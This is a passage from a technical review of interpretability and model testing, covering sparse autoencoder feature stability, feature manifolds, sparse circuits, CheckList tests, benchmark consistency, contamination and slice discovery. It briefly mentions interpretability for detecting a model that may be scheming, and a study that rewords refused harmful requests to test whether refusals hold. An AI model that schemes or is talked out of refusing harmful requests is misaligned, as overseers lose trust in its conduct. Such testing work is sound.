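*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that if separate training runs produce different features, they can't all have recovered the true ones. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the features are correct, because every run could make the same mistake, such as learning a single feature for "blue square" instead of one for "blue" and one for "square".

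Accurate reconstruction also does not show that a dictionary has settled on particular features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, a dictionary rebuilt the activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features closely matched. After 50 million tokens, 29% did. The researchers also prove that the features must eventually converge as the data grow, but their proof relies on the disputed assumption that all the best solutions share one set of features.

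### Concepts that are not single directions

The disagreement may arise because some concepts have no single direction. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak claim, that networks represent some features as directions, from a strong claim, that they represent all or nearly all features this way. Smith considers the weak claim well supported and the strong one speculative.

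Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found curved arrangements of activations, known as *feature manifolds*, in Llama 3.1 8B (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026). The activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for colours form a curved surface. When the researchers moved the activations gradually from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, so the model seems to use the shape.

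A sparse autoencoder can only describe a loop with straight directions. In a toy experiment, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained dictionaries on points around a circle (*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, 2025). Dictionaries with 4, 8 or 24 entries divided the circle into arcs, one for each entry, and more arcs made the loss slightly lower. But if the points fill the circle evenly, the arcs can begin anywhere. Rotating all the arcs of the 8-entry dictionary by ten degrees changes every entry, and the dictionary works just as well. Bhalla and colleagues argue that different seeds can naturally produce different but equally valid descriptions in this way.

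This also makes features hard to count, since the same circle can have 4, 8 or 24 entries. Bhalla and colleagues propose treating the whole shape as the unit, which could make an inventory possible again, and perhaps shorter. But they found that current dictionaries spread each shape across overlapping groups of features, which makes it hard to reassemble.

Manifolds could also make a large dictionary much less useful than its size suggests. Michaud and colleagues model training as the problem of sharing out *N* entries among features. In their model, the *i*th most common feature has a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and giving it *n* entries reduces its loss in proportion to *n*^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to *N*. If β is smaller, it grows only as

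*N*^((1+β)/(1+α))

because extra arcs on common shapes reduce the loss more than rare new features do. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, a dictionary with ten times as many entries would find only 5.4 times as many features. In a simulation where just the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary with 100 million entries found 3 million features and spent nearly all the rest on that one shape.

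Whether this happens in practice is unknown. If features followed Zipf's law exactly, α would be 0 and the problem could not arise. Michaud and colleagues also found that when points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the dictionaries soon stopped adding arcs.

### What stays the same between runs

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues gave the best reply to the seed results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026). They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2, each from a different seed. They called a feature stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

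The researchers removed random sets of stable and unstable features, taking four times as many unstable ones because these were active less often. Removing the unstable features still did far less damage to the rebuilt activations and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable features also tended to track superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic labels, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

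Together, the unstable features of one dictionary span a *subspace*, the set of all points that can be reached by combining their directions. A subspace calculated from one run fitted the unstable features of other runs almost as well as their own subspaces did, so roughly the same subspace recurred across runs even though the individual directions did not.

To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Overlapping directions in a small space are therefore enough to cause instability, though the researchers note that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model arises the same way.

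How many features are stable also depends on the design of the dictionary:

| Rule for choosing active features | Average number active | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK (keep only the 64 most active) | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

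The most stable design rebuilds the activations least accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues partly avoided this trade-off by pooling stable features from several runs into a new dictionary, which was about as accurate as an ordinary one.

These results are good evidence that dictionaries pick up real structure. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, most of the stable features disappeared, although the automatic labels could still score well. A feature that appears in 95 runs is also a much better candidate for further study than one that appears in only one.

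But the results don't provide a unique list of features. A shared subspace can be divided into features in many ways, and the unstable features span a large one, the equivalent of about 60% of the layer's dimensions. More training doesn't remove the instability, since about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. These features have a small effect on average over ordinary text, but a feature that mattered only for one rare and dangerous kind of request would barely affect that average.

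The usual test for a shared feature, a decoder cosine cut-off of 0.7, may also be too generous. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from a vision model (DINOv2 or SigLIP), separately removed its partner from another seed's dictionary, and compared the changes in the model's output. Li counted the two effects as matching if they differed by no more than half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with none when the second dictionary had random directions. The similarity of the decoder directions predicted well which pairs would match, but the best cut-off was a cosine of 0.96. At least in these models, many features that pass the usual test would not be interchangeable.

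### How the features work together

Even a complete, atomic and unique list of features would not determine what a model does, because two models can use the same features differently. Suppose two toy models have the same two features: *A* is 1 if the user asks for the dose of a drug, and *B* is 1 if the user is a nurse. The first model gives the dose when ReLU(*A* + *B* − 1) is 1, so it answers only nurses. The second gives it when ReLU(*A* − *B*) is 1, so it answers everyone except nurses.

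The rules for combining features are in the weights, and there are far more possible combinations than features. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and many behaviours depend on more than two features at once.

Attempts to trace these combinations have had mixed results. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of them. A *circuit* is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. Marks and colleagues built circuits out of dictionary features, but needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues obtained more readable circuits from commercial models, but had to work out the circuits separately for each prompt and could not fully explain what determines which parts of the text the attention steps draw on.

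*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) raises a more basic problem. A dictionary trained on one layer's activations finds patterns that summarise those activations well, but the model's computations may use different patterns.

Some researchers therefore divide up the weights instead. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a language model's weights into small components, only a few of which should matter for any one input. They test this by switching off many of the others, including sets chosen to break the model's behaviour. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, link each component to the activation features it reads or writes, and apply their method to Qwen3-8B. They use these links partly because the weights can otherwise be split in more than one way, so the uniqueness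 problem also arises for weights.

### The case for aiming at full understanding

Some researchers accept most of these criticisms and still think a full mechanistic account is worth pursuing. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be badly wrong. With a debugger, the programmer can look inside the running program and quickly find the false assumptions. Gao thinks looking inside matters most when behaviour can't distinguish between two hypotheses, for example when a model may be scheming.

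Gao's other main argument is that future AI systems will probably differ greatly from present ones. A developer who knows why a safety method works is more likely to predict when it will fail than one who only knows that it has worked so far. Gao also thinks the field can measure its progress, although every existing method gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strictest available measures.

The most concrete progress comes from networks designed to be easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit then has few connections, so the model is less able to spread a concept over many units. The circuits for 20 simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

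One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. One unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.
3. That value makes the model predict the matching mark.

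Across the tasks, the models still performed well when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, and did badly when they froze the circuit instead.

In another circuit, the model averages a signal for open brackets over the whole preceding text to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A tester might have found this failure by chance, but the researchers used the circuit to work out which inputs would cause it.

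*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later extended the result to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which was not true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary model used for comparison.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues conclude that their method can't fully explain the leading models or produce interpretable replacements for them. They hope small sparse models will reveal patterns that also appear in large ones, and that sparse circuits will be easier for automated tools to analyse.

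A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that full understanding is possible even in principle, because "reality is very detailed, AIs inherit a lot of that detail". To answer even one question about a model with certainty, a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network changes the answer. Gao concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible" but thinks the potential benefit is large enough to justify trying.

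Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also suggest the smaller goal of explaining how a large model handles one narrow kind of input, such as requests that it refuses, without explaining the rest of the network. Their technique, which might make this possible, is to train sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with *bridges* that translate between the two sets of activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other quotation mark.

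## Test suites that check one behaviour at a time

Without a full list of features, developers have to test a model from the outside, usually by measuring its accuracy on *held-out* examples, which they set aside before training. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that these examples often share the gaps and biases of the training data, and that a single percentage doesn't show where the model fails. Their proposed method, CheckList, borrows from software engineering the practice of testing what a program does without reading its code. Developers use it to build a *behavioural test suite*, an organised set of cases that each check one expected behaviour.

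### Testing negation in three ways

CheckList organises tests in a grid. The rows are capabilities that most language tasks need, such as vocabulary, negation, the order of events, and robustness to typing errors. The columns are three types of test, and the tester tries to fill every cell. Negation in *sentiment analysis*, the task of deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, shows how the three types differ.

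A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple examples with known answers. For instance, "I didn't love the food" should come out as negative. To get many such cases, the tester writes a template:

I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}

Combining two negations ("didn't", "can't say I"), two verbs ("love", "like") and three things ("food", "flight", "service") gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences with the same expected answer. Adding ten entries to each list would give 12 × 12 × 13 = 1,872 sentences. The CheckList software can also use a language model to suggest words for a gap, and the tester then sorts the suggestions.

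An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the output. For example, replacing "Denver" with "San Jose" in "I didn't love the food in Denver" should not change a sentiment model's prediction. A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not the opposite way. Adding "I wouldn't fly with them again" to a complaint should not raise the sentiment score.

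Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, write the general rule behind such tests as

*P*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*P*(*x*))

where *x* is the original input, *f* the change to it, *P* the model's output and *g* the expected effect on that output. In an invariance test, *g* changes nothing. In a directional test, an inequality often replaces the equals sign. For example, CheckList counts a failure if the sentiment score rises by more than 0.1 after the tester adds a negative phrase.

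Neither rule requires the correct answer for *x*, so testers can apply both to real text that nobody has labelled, such as the tweets to airlines that Ribeiro and colleagues used. But a model that labelled every text neutral would pass every invariance test, so testers also need some cases with known answers.

### What CheckList found in 2019 and 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019, and got similar results the following April. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, two research models they had trained further on film reviews. The table gives the percentage of cases each model failed.

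| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

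The high rates for BERT and RoBERTa in the second row are unsurprising, because their training data had no neutral label. In the other types of test, changing a place name altered Google's prediction in 20.8% of cases, and adding a phrase such as "You are lame" raised its sentiment score in 34.6%.

BERT and RoBERTa did much better on real film reviews, where they were right on 91.5% and 93.9% of sentences containing some form of negation. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the original data can be misleading because it doesn't isolate the capability. A reviewer who writes "not funny" may also write "dull", and the model can get the answer from "dull" alone. Another possible explanation for the gap is that the templates are unrealistic, since few reviewers write "given it's a Tuesday".

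Both results correctly describe the same models on different inputs. The film reviews show how often the models fail on that kind of text, and the templates show that they don't handle negation reliably in general. Passing a template test is also limited evidence. The commercial services correctly labelled sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues warn that this shows only that the services are not unfair enough to fail such a simple test, not that they are fair.

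### Testers only test what they think of

A test suite is limited by what its writers think to test. Ribeiro and colleagues ran two studies to find out whether CheckList helps people think of more tests. In one, the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service spent about five hours using the method. Customers had been reporting bugs in the service for years, and the team already had its own tests for negation. The team still thought of about 30 new tests, had time to build about 20, and found many bugs it had not known about. This study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many bugs the team would have found in five hours without CheckList.

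In the other study, Ribeiro and colleagues divided eighteen people with experience of language models equally into three groups. The participants spent two hours testing a version of BERT that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The table gives the average per person.

| | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
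| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the list. Templates increased the number of cases about fortyfold but raised the number of bugs found by less than one per person, which is within the spread of the results. Unaided testers had mainly overlooked whole areas, and the short list fixed much of that.

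A list of behaviours can still be incomplete. The Microsoft team tested hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and implied negation such as "I wish it was good", neither of which the researchers had thought of. Newer tools therefore have models write the tests. *ProbeLLM* (2026) generates questions and groups the ones a model gets wrong into recurring types of failure. Some auditor models invent whole scenarios.

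### Negation in newer models

The 2020 failure rates are out of date, but negation can still cause errors. Racharak and colleagues ran CheckList-style tests, including tests of negation, on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash and found various linguistic bugs. But they used only 50 messages for sentiment, and a pass rate of, for example, 80% on 50 cases would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

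Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built a much larger test of 105,048 prompt pairs from six existing benchmarks. A pair might be "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the original question correctly, the researchers checked whether it gave a different answer to the negated one. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer about 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. Both models came out in 2026 and already have successors.

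These questions are strange, though. The researchers had a language model check that each one was grammatical and clear, but told it not to penalise unusual wording. Someone who hears "What is never the capital of India?" might well assume the speaker made a mistake and answer "New Delhi". A model that gives the same answer may still interpret "The food is not poor" correctly, so failures on artificial inputs may not carry over to natural ones either.

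The form of the negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy for the same negation written as a prefix, as in "unlikely", and as the word "not". A suite that used only one form could mislead readers about accuracy on the other.

### Humanity's First Exam

General-purpose models can do far more than label sentiment, so a modern suite has to cover many more tasks. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark from Google, test 20 basic skills, such as counting objects, reversing strings and following the direction of an arrow. Each question targets one skill, like a minimum functionality test. The researchers built the benchmark in four steps:

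1. They looked at simple mistakes by AI models that people had shared on social media, worked out which skills were involved, and wrote new *seed* questions for each skill. They kept a seed only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four attempts.
2. They wrote variants of each seed that changed details such as names, word order or layout but kept the skill and the difficulty the same. Each variant also had to make at least one model fail.
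3. Four people tried each seed with no tools except a pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The researchers dropped the seed and its variants if fewer than three people solved it.
4. They removed questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers, which left 136 *families* of one seed and three variants, or 544 questions.

One family uses words in coloured letters. In the seed, the model has to name the colour of the second letter in each word. In the variants, it has to do this for the third letter, the vowels or the second consonant.

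The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The human testers got 90.8% of the final seeds right, so the best models probably make fewer mistakes than a person working without tools. But when the models had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, their average fell to 85.8%.

### How the consistency score works

Each model answers each question six times. If *c* of the six answers are correct, its single-try accuracy on that question is *c*/6. The consistency score is the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct:

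C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *c*, and C(6, 4) is 15. A model scores 1 for six correct answers, 5/15 (about 33%) for five, 1/15 (about 7%) for four, and 0 for three or fewer. The score for a family is the product of the scores for its four questions, and the final result is the average over all families.

Suppose a model answers each of the four questions in a family six times and makes one mistake, on the fourth question. That mistake lowers its single-try accuracy to 23/24, or about 96%, but lowers its family score to 1 × 1 × 1 × ⅓, or about 33%.

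The consistency score is harsher than single-try accuracy, but it also shows how mistakes are spread across questions. If the top five models made mistakes at random on 3% of attempts, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. They actually do so 85.8% of the time, so their mistakes must be concentrated on particular questions.

On single questions, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9% right at least once in four attempts and 97.5% right all four times, so its failures are nearly always on the same few questions. For the smaller GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 85.4% and 60.9%, so it often gets a question right on one attempt and wrong on another. Asking several times and taking the most common answer could reduce GPT-6 Luna's mistakes but would hardly affect GPT-6.2 Astra's.

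A description of a model should include its consistency as well as its accuracy, especially for automated work in which a single error can spoil the result. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that two models can each score 50% without giving the same answer to any question. Similarly, one model can score 50% on two phrasings of a test while getting different questions right each time, so comparing the scores would not reveal the inconsistency.

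A model's pass on one question can also reveal little about how it will do on similar ones. Among the top 12 models, most families with any wrong answers had them on only one of the four questions. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, while the other three questions together had only 11 wrong answers, so a tester who used only those three would have seen few errors.

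Settings and scoring rules also affect the score. GPT-6.2 Astra's family score fell from 92.4% to 74.3% when the model reasoned less before each answer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%, but would have scored 67.4% if Kelly and colleagues had not counted refusals as failures.

The researchers chose questions that had made earlier models fail, so the 85.8% does not estimate how reliable the models are on everyday questions. There is also no human score to compare it with, because each person answered each seed only once and never saw the variants.

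The results also give another reason not to rely on the testers' imagination. Skills that people found harder tended to be easier for the models (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right, while the models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Testers who judged difficulty by their own experience would look for failures in the wrong places, so it made sense to begin with mistakes that users had seen.

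### Faulty test cases

Generating thousands of cases is easy, but some of them will be wrong. Racharak and colleagues give an example from their own negation rule, which requires the answer to reverse when "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" becomes "would it be not uncommon". But "not uncommon" means roughly "common", so the answer should stay the same, and applying the rule strictly would fail a correct model.

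Automatic grading can also exaggerate failures. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, turn safety claims in developers' documentation into tests. To test a claim that a model refuses harmful requests, they reword requests that the model has refused and check whether it still refuses. They tried 1,836 reworded prompts on two models, and automatic classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a refusal seemed to have turned into compliance. People checked these cases and confirmed only 19. In the rest, the rewording had changed the intent of the request or the model had not really complied. Without the human check, the reported number of failures would have been about 16 times as high.

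Some researchers filter test cases before using them. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes a suite that checks variants of 100 seed questions for validity and uses only the variants that pass. Human review can remove many questions. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of the 251 families whose seeds people could solve, because of ambiguity, wrong answers or similar faults.

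### Tests that leak into training data

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. A high score may then reflect memory instead of ability, a problem known as *contamination*.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports unusually direct evidence of leaked test questions. The researchers tested four *base models*, which are models that have not yet been trained further to act as assistants. They gave each model some solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question and its reference answer, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing.

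ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. In one HumanEval problem, it even reproduced the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

The researchers then marked every leaked question as wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. This adjustment penalises models for leaked questions they might have solved anyway, and it misses any question that a model memorised but did not write out.

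Testers can respond by keeping questions private. Kelly and colleagues published 112 questions and withheld the other 432. The questions and answers in a financial dataset were kept off the web until its release, and *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) also looks for leaks by comparing models whose training data ends at different dates. But outsiders can't check private questions for errors, which are common enough to matter.

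Another response is to change the questions, as the benchmark MaxxBench does by altering the requirements or starting code of 89 public programming tasks. *Benchleaking* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the altered ones, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% and 62.5%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder, but one would also expect a drop if the models had been trained too closely on the originals.

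Language models can also write new questions from scratch. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tests whether such questions are new by hiding part of each one and asking a model to fill it in, which should be difficult unless the model has seen the question before. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed the hidden part correctly much less often for the new questions than for those in existing benchmarks.

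### Tests that have become too easy

Even a test that never leaks stops being useful once nearly every model passes it, a problem researchers call *saturation*. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) notes that leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that was once a standard measure of progress. Contamination makes this worse. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that much of the information left in such a test comes from the few questions that are still hard and have not leaked.

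Stricter scoring, like the usual solution of writing harder questions, can help distinguish models with similar scores. The top five models on Humanity's First Exam are within about two points of each other on single-try accuracy, but their family scores range from 80.5% to 92.4%. With margins of error of four to six points, the family scores can separate the first model from the fifth, but not each model from the next.

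Developers often stop reporting scores on saturated tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports, for example, that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out without published scores for MMLU or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. It cautions that developers may also leave out a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons, so a missing score doesn't prove that the model would have done well.

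## Measuring performance on subgroups of inputs

Testers can learn more from a large test set than a model's overall score by sorting the existing cases into groups and measuring accuracy on each group. A group of inputs that share a stated property is called a *slice*. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Some of these models had learned to look for a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. They often missed collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, who had probably not been treated yet.

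### Slices and error slices

A *slicing function* *g* defines a slice exactly: *g*(*x*) is 1 if the input *x* belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't. In the X-ray example, *g*(*x*) is 1 for an image of a collapsed lung with no drain. Let ℓ(*x*) be the model's *loss* on *x*, a measure of how wrong its output is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate. In the usual definition, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out in *GH-ESD*, a slice is an *error slice* if

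E[ℓ(*x*) | *g*(*x*) = 1] − E[ℓ(*x*)] > τ

The left side is the average loss within the slice minus the average loss over all inputs, and τ is a margin the tester chooses.

This condition alone is too easy to meet. The set of all a model's mistakes meets it with an error rate of 100%, but does not show what went wrong. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) therefore also ask for a slice that is as *coherent* as possible, meaning that its members share something a person can recognise.

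Testers choose some slices in advance, such as languages or age groups. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 audit in which Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial facial recognition models were much less accurate for women with darker skin. To measure a slice like this, testers need labels that show which cases belong to it, and most test sets have few such labels. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) looked at the 20 most popular text projects on a platform for sharing evaluation results. Nearly all the slices in these projects used existing labels or properties that a short program can compute, such as text length.

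Like the writers of capability tests, people who choose slices in advance find only the weaknesses they think to look for. A *slice discovery* algorithm instead searches the test results for groups of inputs with many errors.

### How a good average hides a weak slice

Suppose a model is right on 95% of 10,000 test cases but on only 70% of a slice of 200.

| | Cases | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
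| Slice | 200 | 60 | 70.0% |
| Everything else | 9,800 | 440 | 95.5% |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 95.0% |

Suppose a model is 95% accurate on 10,000 test cases but only 70% accurate on a subgroup of 200. That subgroup has 2% of the cases and 12% of the errors. Raising its accuracy to 95% would prevent 50 errors but increase overall accuracy only to 95.5%, so the overall score gives developers little reason to look for the problem.

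The score on the slice is less precise than the score on the full test set. The 95% margin of error for 200 cases is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.064, or about 6 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for the full set. The true accuracy on the slice is probably between 64% and 76%, which is still far below 95%. To halve the margin, the tester would need 800 cases from the slice, which means collecting 40,000 cases in all if 2% of inputs belong to it.

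### Testing many slices causes false alarms

If the tester suspected this slice from the start, 60 errors instead of the expected ten would be enough to show that the model does worse on it. But a discovery algorithm may try 1,000 candidate slices. Even if the model were equally accurate on all of them, statistical tests at the 5% level would wrongly flag about one in 20, or 50 slices.

A slice of 200 cases is flagged if it has at least 16 errors. The simplest way to reduce false alarms is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests and so raises the minimum to 25 errors. The slice with 60 errors is still well above this. But a slice with a true accuracy of 90% would now be flagged only about one time in seven, down from six in seven, so the tester would miss many moderate weaknesses.

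A less strict approach is to limit the expected share of flags that are false. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) does this in its tests for finding groups that a model serves badly. With a ceiling of 5%, a tester who flags 40 slices can expect at most about two to be false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a common way to apply such a ceiling. It ranks the 1,000 results from the least to the most likely to arise by chance, compares the *k*th probability with 5% × *k*/1,000, and flags everything up to the last result that falls below its threshold. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies the procedure to 26 simulated groups and reports that one of its own tests detects more of the real disparities than an ordinary *t*-test, especially when the data are skewed.

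A search for subgroups where a model performs poorly often has no fixed number of tests. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) describes Slice Finder, a tool that starts with an allowance for false alarms, uses some of it on each test, and adds to it whenever a test finds a significant slice. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) calculate bounds that hold for all groups at once, even if there are infinitely many. Their method can therefore certify that a model performs adequately on some groups and flag groups where it doesn't.

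Testers can also check flagged slices on fresh data. Only two or three of the 50 false alarms would be flagged again. But getting 200 fresh cases from a slice that makes up 2% of inputs would take another 10,000 test cases.

### How Domino discovers slices

Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues developed at Stanford, searches for weak slices in images and medical recordings. It needs only the inputs, the correct labels and the model's predictions, with no access to the inside of the model. In one of their examples, a classifier has to say whether a photo contains a bird. Most birds in its training photos appear against the sky, so it reports birds in empty skies too. Domino works in three steps:

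1. **Embed.** A separate network, such as CLIP, turns each photo into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. CLIP learned from photos with captions, so it can also turn a phrase into an embedding, and a photo of an empty sky ends up close to the phrase "empty sky".
2. **Slice.** A statistical model divides the photos into groups whose members look alike and have the same kinds of error.
3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in each group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class, here "no bird". It then searches thousands of candidate phrases for the one that best matches what is left, which should be something like "sky".

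The statistical model in the second step is a *mixture model*. It treats each slice as a cloud of points in the space of embeddings, with its own mix of correct labels and predicted labels. How well a photo fits a slice depends on the product

P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × P(correct label | slice)^γ × P(predicted label | slice)^γ

The photos of empty skies are close together, and most have the correct label "no bird" and the prediction "bird", so they fit well in one slice. The exponent γ sets how much the labels count. If γ is zero, each slice contains photos that look alike, whether or not the classifier got them wrong. If γ is very large, the photos in a slice share the same kind of error but may have nothing else in common. An algorithm alternates between estimating how strongly each photo belongs to each slice and adjusting the slices to fit.

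To evaluate Domino, the researchers built 1,235 test problems, each with a known weak slice. They made some slices rare in the training data, gave others many wrong labels, and created misleading correlations like the one between birds and sky. The problems covered ordinary photos, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the known slice in 36% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For the photos, its top-ranked description was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

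Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the weak slices, so a search that finds nothing is poor evidence that a model has no weak slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give developers "a false sense of security". On slices with a misleading correlation, a baseline that sorted photos by correct and predicted label did better than Domino's mixture model.

The researchers also tried using the tested classifier's own activations as embeddings, as earlier methods often had. On ordinary photos, these were nearly 15 points worse at finding the classifier's mistakes than embeddings from general-purpose networks, although the gap was much smaller for mistakes caused by misleading correlations. A classifier that relies on the sky has to represent it, but may not represent a property it has failed to learn.

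Later algorithms do better on the same kind of test. Yu and colleagues search directly for a set of high-loss cases whose embeddings are close neighbours. On average, 47% to 61% of the ten cases their method placed most firmly in a slice belonged to the known weak slice, depending on its type. For Domino, the range was 36% to 53%.

### Do people draw the right conclusions?

After an algorithm discovers a slice, someone still has to work out what its cases have in common. Johnson and colleagues tested whether people can do this correctly. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photos and chose five kinds of object, including giraffes and broccoli. For each, they took four slices from Domino, four from another algorithm called PlaneSpot, and four random samples of the model's errors as a baseline, for 60 slices in all.

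Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each looked at 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw 20 photos, described a group they thought the model did badly on, and marked the photos that matched their description. Three students saw each slice, and the study produced 180 hypotheses in total.

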